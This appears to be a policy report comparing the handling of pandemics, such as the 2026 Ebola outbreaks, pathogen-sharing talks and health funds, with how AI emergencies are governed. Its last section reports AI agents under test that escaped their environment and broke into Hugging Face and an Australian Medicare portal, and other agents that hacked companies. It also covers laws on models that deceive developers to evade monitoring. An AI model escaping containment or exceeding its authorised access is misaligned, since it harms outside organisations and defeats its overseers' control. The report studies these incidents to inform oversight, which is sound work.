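An earlier review of 41 outbreaks in five countries had found that only about half met the detection target and about half met the response target. Uganda appointed an incident commander within three hours of confirming its first case. Of its 20 patients, 15 were infected in Congo and only five in Uganda. WHO's Emergency Committee praised the government for controlling the outbreak quickly, as there had been no new cases since 16 July (WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026)).

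The ministry was assessing its own response, and the result was partly due to chance. The first known patient spent three days in a private hospital in Kampala, and a community leader raised the alert. Ugandan officials had also received informal notice of suspected cases in Ituri, although formal data-sharing across the border worked poorly. But the small number of local infections is strong evidence that the response worked, whatever the exact timings were.

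Congo was much slower. The alert reached WHO about 34 days after the estimated first case around 1 April. Even counting from the nurse on 24 April, it took 11 days.

This late start made every later task harder. Uganda's teams identified 831 contacts for 20 cases, or about 42 per case. At that rate, Congo's 246 suspected cases on 15 May would have meant tracing roughly 10,000 people at once. At 480 new cases a week, with each contact needing 21 days of follow-up, the number under observation would be:

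480 × 3 weeks × 42 ≈ 60,000 people

A late start does not explain everything, though. On average, each case in Uganda led to 0.25 further local cases. Had Congo brought transmission down to that level as soon as it declared the outbreak, the first 246 cases would have led to only about 80 more:

246 ÷ (1 − 0.25) ≈ 328 cases in total

Congo could not do this during a war. By late November, WHO had verified at least 94 attacks on health care since the emergency began. After one attack, which killed 66 civilians, responders lost track of more than 1,000 contacts. Fighting also forced WHO's team to leave the Mongbwalu area, one of the places where the agencies had just reported success.

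Kapila doubts that conflict explains most of the failure. One study of the 2018–2020 epidemic found that violence seriously disrupted the response, while another found only a modest link between violence and transmission. He thinks aid cuts explain more, but that conflict and cuts together are still not a sufficient explanation. The evidence is too thin to settle this. Counts of violent incidents also miss places that health workers avoid because they expect an attack. Uganda had also relied on American health aid, so the cuts alone cannot explain the difference between the two countries.

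The division among global bodies cannot explain why Uganda contained the virus and Congo did not, because both countries dealt with the same WHO, Africa CDC and emergency declaration. Uganda had trained teams, emergency stocks and nearly 20 years of experience with such outbreaks. It also faced a handful of imported cases, while Congo's epidemic had been growing undetected. Kenya and Nigeria dealt with the same bodies and declaration. Kenya had nine cases in October and Nigeria had one, and by mid-November both had begun the 42-day countdown to the end of their outbreaks.

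Despite this comparison, the division may still have done harm. Congo depends on foreign agencies for money, staff and supplies, so it suffers more when they coordinate badly than a government that can run its own response. Uganda had a mild form of the same problem, as some partners worked outside the official coordination structure, but with 20 patients the ministry could contain the outbreak anyway. This practice does far more damage when a hundred organisations are responding to more than 400 new patients a week.

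## Proposals to centralize or consolidate the system

Reformers explain the failures of the COVID-19 response in four main ways, and each explanation calls for a different remedy.

In its 2021 report, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response found that the system had too little central authority. For years, states had given WHO new tasks without enough power or money to carry them out, and national leaders had never agreed on a common strategy. The G20 High Level Independent Panel's *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (2021) put more weight on money and called for at least $75 billion more in international finance over five years. That would at least double existing spending, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *G20 High Level Independent Panel Releases Report on Financing the Global Commons*.

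Officials in countries that receive health aid complain more about the number of bodies, each with its own forms, audits and deliveries. A fourth explanation is that the states were at fault. The South Centre (2021), a think tank of developing countries, pointed out that a few rich countries had secured most of the vaccine supply while ignoring WHO's pleas. Governments that ignored WHO in 2021 might have ignored a better-designed institution too.

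These explanations are compatible, and the Independent Panel accepted parts of all four. It judged its own proposals by asking whether they would have stopped the COVID-19 pandemic, and it believed they would have. But that belief assumes that governments would have gone along with the new arrangements in a crisis, and if the fourth explanation is right, they might not have.

### A council of national leaders

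The Independent Panel wanted a Global Health Threats Council led by presidents and prime ministers. The UN General Assembly would endorse its members and appoint two of its three co-chairs, and the G20 would nominate the third. The council would keep leaders interested between pandemics and publicly report on countries' progress towards WHO's targets.

The Panel also proposed a financing facility that would raise $5 billion to $10 billion a year for preparedness, with larger and richer economies paying the most. After a pandemic declaration, the facility could bring forward its members' future contributions and release $50 billion to $100 billion at short notice. The council would decide which existing agencies received the money.

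The main argument for involving national leaders is that health ministers cannot order a whole government to prepare. *Remarks delivered by Dr Sudhvir Singh* describes the Panel's finding that governments saw preparedness as a job for health ministries and involved prime ministers and finance ministers only in a crisis.

The council would have had little power over rich countries, though. It could have offered money to poorer countries, but it could only have praised or criticised countries that didn't need the money. Its members would also have been the leaders who were buying up vaccines. G20 leaders held an emergency summit by video on 26 March 2020 and promised to work together, but their governments still competed for protective equipment and then for vaccines. A standing council might have built more trust beforehand, but its members would still have answered to voters at home.

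Think Global Health also criticized the council, arguing that it seemed certain to weaken WHO significantly and might build a separate structure instead of working with the existing one. Fletcher (2022), in *WHO and Member States Outline Positions on Health Emergencies Reform*, reported that a WHO paper instead supported a Global Health Emergency Council under WHO's own auspices. Health Policy Watch reported that WHO's wider plan, which combined more than 300 recommendations from earlier reviews, also raised fears of duplication. Governments created neither council.

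### New powers for WHO

The Panel's proposals for WHO addressed the delays in Wuhan more directly. WHO would be able to publish information about a dangerous outbreak without the government's approval. Its experts would hold standing visas and could reach outbreak sites at short notice. The Director-General would serve a single seven-year term and so would not need to please governments to win re-election.

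Even so, the Panel would have kept most of the existing division of labour and put more authority above it. It proposed that WHO should lead and coordinate the response to a pandemic but, in most circumstances, leave purchasing and supplies to others. It also advised against creating new agencies to deliver aid.

States accepted the proposals that required little of them. On 31 May 2021 the World Health Assembly agreed to strengthen WHO's ability to assess outbreaks but did not back wider powers to investigate or to publish without permission, according to The Phnom Penh Post. The 2024 amendments to the health regulations did not add those powers either. States also resisted making WHO more financially independent. In January 2022 the United States was opposing a plan to raise states' regular dues, according to four officials cited in Reuters' *US opposes plans to strengthen WHO* (2022).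 WHO's members had refused such increases for years before the pandemic, according to Think Global Health, though they agreed to one in May 2022.

Austria's proposal for a standing committee on emergencies was easier to accept, and Tedros supported it. WHO's Executive Board, a group of member states that meets twice a year, had held its special session on COVID-19 almost nine months after the emergency was declared, Devex reported. The committee now advises WHO's emergencies programme and, according to WHO, has to coordinate with the programme's oversight committee and the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board to avoid duplicating work.

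### A board of health and finance ministers

The G20's advisers proposed a different central body, a Global Health Threats Board of health and finance ministers. It would oversee a Global Health Threats Fund at the World Bank, to which governments would pay contributions agreed in advance. Devex reported that the fund's investment board could serve as a committee of the Threats Board.

The model was the Financial Stability Board, which large economies set up after the 2008 financial crisis to agree on common standards for banks. Singh noted that both the G20 panel and a European commission under the Italian economist Mario Monti had made this comparison. A weak bank can bring down banks in other countries, and an undetected outbreak can spread across borders, so each country has an interest in its neighbours' safety.

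The comparison is weaker on enforcement. The Financial Stability Board has no power to compel states either, but its members include regulators who can fine or close a bank at home. No health minister has comparable power over a provincial official who hides an outbreak. The financial board also represents mainly large economies, because the largest banks are there. Outbreaks often begin in countries that would not have a seat on a similar health board. Those countries had reason to fear, as critics of the Pandemic Fund's first design did, that rich states would control the money.

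In October 2021, G20 governments formed a task force of finance and health officials instead of the board that the panel had proposed. The task force can discuss preparedness but has no fund to direct. The Pandemic Fund resembles the fund that the panel wanted, except that contributions are voluntary.

| Proposed in 2021 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A council of national leaders with influence over money | Does not exist |
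| WHO may publish and investigate without a government's approval | Not granted |
| One seven-year term for the Director-General | Five-year terms, with one re-election allowed |
| States' dues to cover two thirds of WHO's core budget | Half by the end of the decade |
| An Executive Board committee on emergencies | Created |
| $5 billion to $10 billion a year for preparedness, shared by formula | Nearly $3 billion in voluntary commitments to the Pandemic Fund, in total |
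| A treaty within six months | Adopted after four years, but not yet open for signature |

The Independent Panel had warned that its package would fail if governments adopted it piecemeal. Its co-chairs' *No time to gamble* (2024) still described the package as urgent, ambitious and practical. The most ambitious parts seem not to have been practical, at least politically. Governments created a committee and a voluntary fund but refused every proposal that would have let anyone else act against their wishes.

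### What the Pandemic Agreement creates

In December 2021 the World Health Assembly decided to negotiate a pandemic treaty, with a deadline of May 2024. It then extended the talks and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025.

Rich and poor countries wanted different things from the pandemic agreement. Many developing countries wanted companies to share their technology. This was the last remaining dispute, and on the final day negotiators worked for more than 24 hours trying to settle it, according to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025). The final text promotes technology transfer "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken, so a company can refuse.

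Rich countries wanted the treaty to include stronger duties to prevent and detect outbreaks, spelled out in an annex. Most developing countries opposed the annex, and the two sides settled on non-binding guidance. Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests, complains that the treaty does not guarantee them extra money for this work. Each side therefore avoided the obligations it feared most, which helps explain why they could agree and why the treaty demands so little.

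The text, which WHO (2025) adopted together with plans for further negotiations, creates four main institutions:

- The Conference of the Parties, in which each state has one vote, will review the treaty every five years and can issue non-binding guidelines.
- The Global Supply Chain and Logistics Network will estimate supply and demand for medical products, coordinate buyers and help build stockpiles. WHO will convene it.
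- The Coordinating Financial Mechanism will study what countries need, keep a public list of sources of money and help governments apply to them.
- The Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing System (PABS) will govern how countries share dangerous pathogens and what they get in return.

These institutions will coordinate existing agencies without merging them. The treaty calls for the organisations best placed to perform the supply network's functions to do so, which probably means that UNICEF and Gavi will keep buying vaccines. The financial mechanism is meant to help provide money from "day zero" of a pandemic, but no state has to contribute. The Conference of the Parties will operate alongside the World Health Assembly and the committee that oversees the health regulations. If some WHO members never ratify the treaty, these bodies will have different memberships and may give different advice.

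The treaty's duties on vaccine sharing are cautiously worded. During a pandemic, each government must "consider" setting aside part of its purchases for countries in difficulty. It "should avoid" holding stockpiles that unnecessarily exceed what it expects to need. Even if Britain had accepted both clauses in 2020, it could probably still have ordered five doses for each of its citizens, as it did. Governments must also try to publish the relevant terms of their vaccine contracts. If they do, it will be an improvement on what happened during COVID-19.

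Article 22 states that nothing in the treaty lets WHO's Director-General or staff direct or change a country's laws or policies. WHO cannot order a country to ban or admit travellers, require vaccinations or impose a lockdown, although opponents had often claimed that the treaty would allow this. WHO also gains no right to enter a country without consent, so the treaty leaves out the powers of investigation that the Independent Panel had most wanted.

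States cannot sign the treaty until the Assembly has adopted the annex on PABS. The treaty takes effect 30 days after 60 states have ratified it. The resolution that WHO (2025) published with the treaty urges states to follow the treaty voluntarily if a pandemic emergency occurs before it takes effect.

### Pathogens in exchange for vaccines

PABS would extend the existing arrangement for pandemic influenza to other pathogens. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Participating manufacturers would sign binding contracts with WHO and share some of the products they develop.

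In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, tests and treatments it produces against the pathogen. It would donate at least 10% of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. WHO would distribute these products according to risk and need. Companies would also make yearly payments, which the annex has yet to define.

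Suppose that participating manufacturers made ten billion doses of vaccine in a year, roughly the scale of world production in 2021. WHO's share would be:

20% × 10 billion = 2 billion doses

10% × 10 billion = 1 billion doses, free of charge

The free doses alone would have roughly matched all the doses COVAX delivered that year. They would also have come sooner than most of COVAX's, because the percentages apply to doses as factories produce them.

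However, this calculation assumes that every large manufacturer takes part and that governments let the doses leave. A company can sign a contract with WHO and still be unable to export, as the Serum Institute was in April 2021. The treaty requires the annex to help manufacturers export vaccines. It also recognises that emergency trade restrictions should be proportionate and temporary, but it does not forbid them. American companies made much of the world's supply of the most effective COVID-19 vaccines, and the United States has left WHO. Its companies could still sign contracts, but their government may do little to encourage them.

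The bargain also has a gap, because the 20% share applies only in a pandemic emergency. It would not have covered mpox in 2024 or Ebola in 2026, which were lower-level international emergencies. For such outbreaks, the treaty provides only that the annex will include "options" for access to products. A country like Congo could therefore have to share its virus at once without any fixed claim to a vaccine.

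### Disputes over the annex

The system's scope is among the matters negotiators have not settled. According to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), delegates at the September 2026 talks broadly agreed to identify pathogens with a regularly updated list and with criteria for new ones. But most rich countries want the definition to "include" these pathogens, which would leave room for others, while many developing countries want a closed definition so that they know what they are promising.

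Countries also disagree about speed. Many, particularly rich ones, want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying such a pathogen. Others want to assess the risk first, because scientists may find a new virus in remote wildlife that poses no immediate danger to people. Some developing countries refuse any legal duty to share in the early stages of an outbreak unless they also get products at that stage. This demand is reasonable, since sharing is most valuable to other countries while the outbreak is still local.

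The hardest issue is whether everyone who uses pathogen data must sign a contract. Developers no longer need a physical sample to start work on a vaccine; Moderna, for example, designed its COVID-19 vaccine from the published genome. If anybody can download a sequence anonymously, WHO may not know which companies used it and cannot ask them for anything in return. Rich countries have favoured anonymous access, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, and have resisted requiring every user to sign a standard contract. Developing countries want users to identify themselves and accept obligations before they get the data.

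Speed is a serious argument for open access. CEPI began its first COVID-19 vaccine programmes 12 days after the Fudan team put the genome on an open website, and they would have started later if each laboratory had first needed to negotiate a contract. But standard terms that everyone knows in advance take only minutes to accept. GISAID, one of the databases that Chinese teams used in January 2020, requires users to register and agree to terms, and researchers used it heavily throughout the pandemic. Registration with standard terms looks like a workable compromise, provided that no open database offers the same sequences without conditions.

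Proposals for laboratory networks differ in how much they centralize control. One approach relies on WHO-coordinated laboratories and WHO-recognised databases. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the "federated model" that the Africa Group prefers, in which samples and data would stay with countries or regions. A manufacturer would sign an access agreement with the country or regional centre and a separate benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

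This model would give African governments leverage they lacked in 2021, because they could withhold access from a company that refused to share. It would also add hand-offs, since a company that wanted to compare virus samples from 12 countries might need 12 access agreements unless regional centres signed for all of them. A common agreement drafted in advance would remove much of the resulting delay, but each centre would still have to release its data promptly during an emergency, when its government might be hoping for better terms.

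Pakistan's delegate told the November meeting that countries would share quickly when they could "see what comes back". Rich countries have little experience of handing over a virus and then waiting years for the vaccine, so they probably underestimate how much this assurance matters. But Britain or Germany may doubt that a right to 20% of future production is worth accepting a system that slows its own scientists. Either side can block an agreement because the negotiators work by consensus.

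WHO member states missed their first deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), the World Health Assembly of May 2026, and asked for another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. On 13 November they reaffirmed their aim of finishing by May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)). Tedros had urged them to agree on a workable system that they could improve later. This is sensible advice for a technical arrangement, but a poor country may suspect that it will have to share its pathogens from the start and that the improvements will never come.

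### The cost of dealing with many funds

Other reformers would leave WHO's authority unchanged and reduce the burden of having so many funders. Global health initiatives are funds and partnerships outside WHO, each with its own board and a specific purpose. After Gavi and before CEPI, donors created the Global Fund in 2002, Unitaid in 2006 and the Global Financing Facility, which supports the health of women and children, in 2015. The Pandemic Fund came last, and none of these funds replaced an older one.

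A health ministry has to deal with several of them at once, as well as with foreign governments and development banks. An example with invented numbers shows what this can cost. Suppose a ministry has five funders. Each requires an application every three years that takes 300 days of staff time, four financial reports a year at 15 days each, an audit that takes 40 days and two visits that take 20 days each. For one funder, the yearly work is:

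300 ÷ 3 + 4 × 15 + 40 + 2 × 20 = 240 days

Separate applications, reports, audits and visits for five funders take the ministry 1,200 working days a year, the work of about five and a half full-time officials if each works 220 days. A joint set would take longer than a single funder's, but much less time than five separate ones. If it took 380 days a year, the ministry would save 820 days, or the work of almost four officials.

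Separate deliveries add to the cost. If three of the funders each send a truck to the same 400 clinics every three months at $100 a stop, transport costs $480,000 a year. One larger truck at $150 a stop would deliver the same supplies for $240,000.

These savings are tiny if the five grants are worth $100 million a year. The stronger argument is that few officials can do the paperwork. A poor country's ministry may have only 15 who can prepare a budget that foreign auditors will accept. More than a third of their time would go to paperwork for funders, and they would also have to write the emergency applications when an outbreak began.

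Combining all the funding and supply chains would create a risk that one failure disrupts several health programs at once. If an auditor finds theft in a shared account, all five funders may suspend payments at the same time, and a strike at a single warehouse could leave clinics without vaccines, malaria drugs and HIV drugs. A shared application and audit format avoids most of this risk because the money and supplies can still move separately.

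### The Lusaka Agenda

In December 2023 governments, funds and civil society groups published the Lusaka Agenda after a long consultation that Kenya and Norway had led. It is a set of principles and binds nobody. It asks the initiatives to make five shifts:

- Strengthen primary health care and the wider health system as well as programmes for single diseases.
- Help countries move towards paying for health services themselves.
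- Work together to reach people whom health services now miss.
- Make strategies and operations fit together, for example through shared planning and reporting.
- Coordinate research, the supply of medical products and regional manufacturing.

Donors had made similar promises before. They signed the Paris Declaration on aid in 2005, formed the International Health Partnership in 2007 to support single national health plans, and launched a joint action plan among twelve agencies in 2019. Ministries were still filling in separate forms when the Lusaka consultation began. This history gives some reason to doubt that another voluntary agreement would work.

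The evidence since then is mixed. In February 2026, allAfrica reports, the Global Fund's board adopted rules for its 2027–2029 grants, and these rules match parts of the agenda. The fund will concentrate on the poorest countries with the most disease, ask governments to contribute more, set dates for ending its support and integrate its work further into national health systems. It will also spend part of a separate $260 million on access to new products and regional manufacturing.

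But the Global Fund attributed these changes to its lack of resources, and it introduced them at the end of 2025, two years after Lusaka and during deep aid cuts. In its announcement, the fund talked about making global health more coherent but did not commit to a common application or audit with Gavi or anyone else. Operational coherence would save ministries the most time, and it is also the shift that requires each fund's board to give up some control.

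The joint Ebola plan by WHO and Africa CDC came closer to shared planning, but Congo's ministry still had to deal with more than one funder.

### Less money and proposals to merge

In 2025 the United States closed most of its aid agency's programmes, and Britain, France and Germany also cut aid. Gavi had asked donors for $11.9 billion for 2026–2030, but at a summit in Brussels that June they promised a little over $9 billion. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, announced that the United States would give nothing more until Gavi had earned back the public's trust, citing concerns about vaccine safety that Gavi rejected. Gavi's board then planned for a budget of $10 billion and a much smaller staff.

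The Global Fund also fell short of the $18 billion it sought, ending with $12.64 billion, or 70%, according to allAfrica. Of this, $10.78 billion will go to countries as grants over three years.

The cuts led to more serious discussion of mergers. In September 2025 the UN Secretary-General proposed closing UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, by the end of 2026 and moving its work into other parts of the UN. Ghana's president, John Mahama, launched the Accra Reset, a campaign for countries to take charge of their own health systems and for the global bodies to adapt to them. Some reformers want to merge Gavi and the Global Fund, which have shared a building in Geneva since 2018.

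Merging Gavi and the Global Fund makes some sense. Gavi pays for malaria vaccines, while the Global Fund pays for bed nets and malaria drugs. A health minister who would rather have more nets and fewer vaccines cannot simply move money between them. A single board could move that money, and a single secretariat would need fewer accountants, lawyers and country managers than two.

The events of 2025 also provide a strong argument against merging Gavi and the Global Fund. The United States refused to fund Gavi but pledged $4.6 billion to the Global Fund that November. If the two had been a single organisation, the dispute over vaccines might have cost both of them American money. A merged fund could have prevented this by letting donors earmark their gifts for malaria or HIV, but it would then have lost much of the flexibility that justified the merger. Merging would also take up managers'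 time for a year or more while their programmes were shrinking.

Funding shortages have so far shrunk the funds but not reduced their number. In February 2026 the Global Fund's board was preparing to choose a new executive director and to appoint a chair for a term ending in 2029, which suggests that it did not expect the fund to close soon. Its executive director, Peter Sands, described the faster withdrawal from countries as "getting out of the way". Ministries that lose a funder will have less paperwork, but this is not the result the Lusaka Agenda called for, in which the funds would coordinate their support before countries took over.

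Scarce funding has probably sped up decisions that boards could make alone, such as dropping less urgent work or asking governments to pay more. It has done less to speed up changes that need several boards to agree, because the funds compete for the same donors and each wants to show them its own results. Some donors are also moving away from shared funds. In late 2025 the United States began signing separate health agreements with African governments, starting with Kenya, and it has asked for pathogen samples as part of such deals. A ministry that signs one has another set of targets to meet and reports to file, and it may give up some of the leverage that the Africa Group is trying to preserve in the PABS talks.

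## How AI emergency functions are divided today

For a comparison with pandemics, an AI emergency can be defined as an AI system causing harm that spreads across borders faster than one government can handle. People may misuse the system, for example to attack hospitals in several countries at once, or the system may act without authorization. Unauthorized action became a practical concern in 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the computers of several outside organisations.

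The known damage from these break-ins was small, so none of them was an emergency in this sense. But they show how fast news of a serious incident would travel, much as a small outbreak tests disease surveillance.

No international body has a mandate for AI emergencies comparable to WHO's for outbreaks. The table applies the seven functions of pandemic preparedness to AI as of late November 2026.

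| Function | Who performs it now | Under what duty | Where nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Developers, affected organisations, national cybersecurity agencies | EU law makes developers of the most powerful models track and report serious incidents; some US states require reports | No outsider routinely watches models that companies have not released |
| Alarm | No international body; the United States and China are building a channel between them | None | Warning all other countries |
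| Field response | The company running the system, the affected organisation, national agencies | Their own mandates and contracts | Stopping a system that runs in another country |
| Development of defences | Companies, government institutes, researchers | EU law makes developers reduce the risks of their own models | Defences for organisations that are not customers |
| Purchasing | Each organisation for itself | None | Buying defences for poorer countries |
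| Financing | National budgets and company budgets | None across borders | An international emergency fund |
| Monitoring | EU regulators, auditors, non-profit investigators, scientific panels | EU law; Illinois law from 2027; otherwise voluntary | Checking whether governments are ready |

### Two notification times

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July and said so publicly the next day (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

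OpenAI then searched its records for similar behaviour. It found that in June an agent researching medical spending had opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in Australia's parliament to reconstruct what followed. Reports date the breach to 18 or 19 June, probably because it happened before dawn on the 19th in Australia. The table counts days from the start of each incident.

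| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Incident starts | 11 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| OpenAI knows its agent did it | 20 July (day 9) | By 12 August (day 54) |
| Affected organisation knows | By 16 July (day 5) | OpenAI's email arrives on 10 September (day 83); staff see it on 11 September (day 84) |
| Public knows | 16 July (day 5); OpenAI's role on 21 July (day 10) | 24 September (day 97) |

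Most of the Medicare delay came before OpenAI had noticed anything, but OpenAI then chose to wait another 29 days before telling those affected. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted more facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He called this a mistake. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, so relying on victims to detect breaches would be unwise. Hugging Face did notice its intruder, but it is a technology company, whereas the Medicare portal was an ageing system that few people were watching.

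The last delay was inside Australia's government. OpenAI had emailed an address for public tip-offs, and nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read the message for almost 36 hours. On 15 September the agency confirmed the flaw, told the national signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September, nine days after the email. The government later complained about late notice, but by 19 September the agency's security chief was also planning to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

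In both cases OpenAI was the only party that could stop its agents. Services Australia could close its own portal, but an agent blocked from one website can try another. By the time OpenAI recognised that the Hugging Face attackers were its own agents, the attack had been over for a week, and no government could have ordered a halt in time. None of the AI laws then in force clearly obliged OpenAI to tell either victim.

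### Duties to report

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to report incidents. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models. A voluntary code of practice, which the leading developers OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Other incidents have longer deadlines, up to 15 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

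Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack was a serious incident under the EU AI Act. The Act defines serious incidents by their harm, such as death, disrupted infrastructure or serious damage to property. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that the attack arguably did not meet this definition. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

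It is also unclear whether the Act covers models under test, since its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research or development before they reach the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes containment and affects the EU market.

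OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. The Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, 20 days after the attack ended, and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests because the Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. By mid-October the Commission had not found that either company had broken the law.

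In the United States, state laws impose these duties. California's law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's law will require a report within 72 hours. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that the 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident has happened, or learns facts that make this reasonable to believe. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will also allow 72 hours and will require independent audits.

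All three states define a critical safety incident in the same narrow way. Three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception takes place outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot know whether all these conditions hold until someone has investigated. California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below their threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. The threshold in the health regulations is much lower, since a state must notify WHO when the answer to any two of four questions is yes.

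The Medicare case shows what the deadlines could and could not change. Suppose the breach had counted as reportable everywhere and the clock had started on 12 August:

- New York's 72 hours would have ended on 15 August.
- The EU code's five days for a cybersecurity breach would have ended on 17 August.
- California's 15 days would have ended on 27 August.

Even California's rule would have produced a report two weeks before OpenAI's email. But the report would have gone to a regulator in California, New York or Brussels, and none of these laws appears to require anyone to pass it on to Australia. The laws also would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, because each deadline starts only when the company learns of the incident. The 24-hour limit in the health regulations has the same weakness.

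No US federal law specifically requires these reports. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that two bills have stalled in Congress. They add that the accord six technology companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadline and doesn't require companies to notify regulators. One of the bills, the FRONTIER Act, would displace the three states' reporting rules. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, warns that a court could strike down the new federal duties but leave the ban on state rules in force. In October a White House working group called reporting a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* mentions no penalty or way of monitoring compliance.

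Other governments are still deciding whether to make AI incident reporting mandatory. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had done so for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). In November 2026, Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. It promised an AI safety regulator and will consider mandatory reporting with set deadlines, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Singapore asked companies in October to share details of incidents immediately. OpenAI agreed to alert those affected once it was confident that an incident had occurred, but did not commit to a deadline (The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*).

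### What companies disclose on their own

Until such laws take effect, the public depends mainly on what companies choose to disclose, which varies. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs after the Hugging Face attack and found three break-ins, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

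These disclosures probably make OpenAI and Anthropic look worse than companies that have searched less thoroughly. A company that expects bad publicity for what it finds has a reason not to look, much as a government that expects trade restrictions has a reason not to report an outbreak.

Several large AI developers have also agreed, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This could help limit misuse, since someone blocked by one company may turn to another. But the Future of Life Institute found the details of how the agreement is used unclear, and governments outside the agreement have no right to the information.

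### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September the White House announced that the United States and China would set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents involving "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's government confirmed the plan the next day but wrote "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both texts, and neither quoted passage defines an incident or sets a deadline.

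The US and China were still building the channel on 11 November, when Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) quoted the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying it would let each country quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in China that month and reached an unwritten understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That account does not mention the incident channel.

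Lee and Hedlin doubt that either government would have much to send through the channel, because companies in both countries do not currently give their governments the necessary information. In China, authority over AI is also spread across multiple bodies, including the internet regulator and three others at the national level. US officials might therefore learn of a dangerous domestic incident from the press, and Chinese officials might first have to settle which body was responsible.

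A working channel would still help if an agent from one country damaged systems in the other, because it could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would not have helped Australia in June. Third countries would depend on the United States or China to pass on any warning, and neither has promised to do so.

### Who could stop a system

A company can shut down its own agents, as long as it knows what they are doing and still controls the computers they run on. If it has published a model's weights (the files that hold what the model has learned), anybody can run a copy, and the company can't shut that copy down.

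Governments have less direct control. The AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market, but this power does little about an unreleased model running in an American data centre. The state laws rely on fines. A government might use a court order or general emergency powers against a company on its own territory, but probably not within the three days the Hugging Face attack lasted. Australia would have had to ask OpenAI or the US government for help.

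### Defences and money

Defences against an AI emergency include repairs to vulnerable software, tools that detect intruding agents, and better controls on the models. Companies have reason to develop these for their own products. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that a "low double-digit percentage" of OpenAI's computing power now went to making its models behave as intended. He also advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites, so people who did not choose to run the agents bear part of the cost.

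Companies decide who gets access to the newest defensive tools. Singapore signed an agreement with Anthropic in October on testing and incident response, but The Straits Times reports that the agreement does not include priority access to unreleased models. Poorer governments have less to offer in such negotiations, and they have no equivalent of Gavi to buy access for them.

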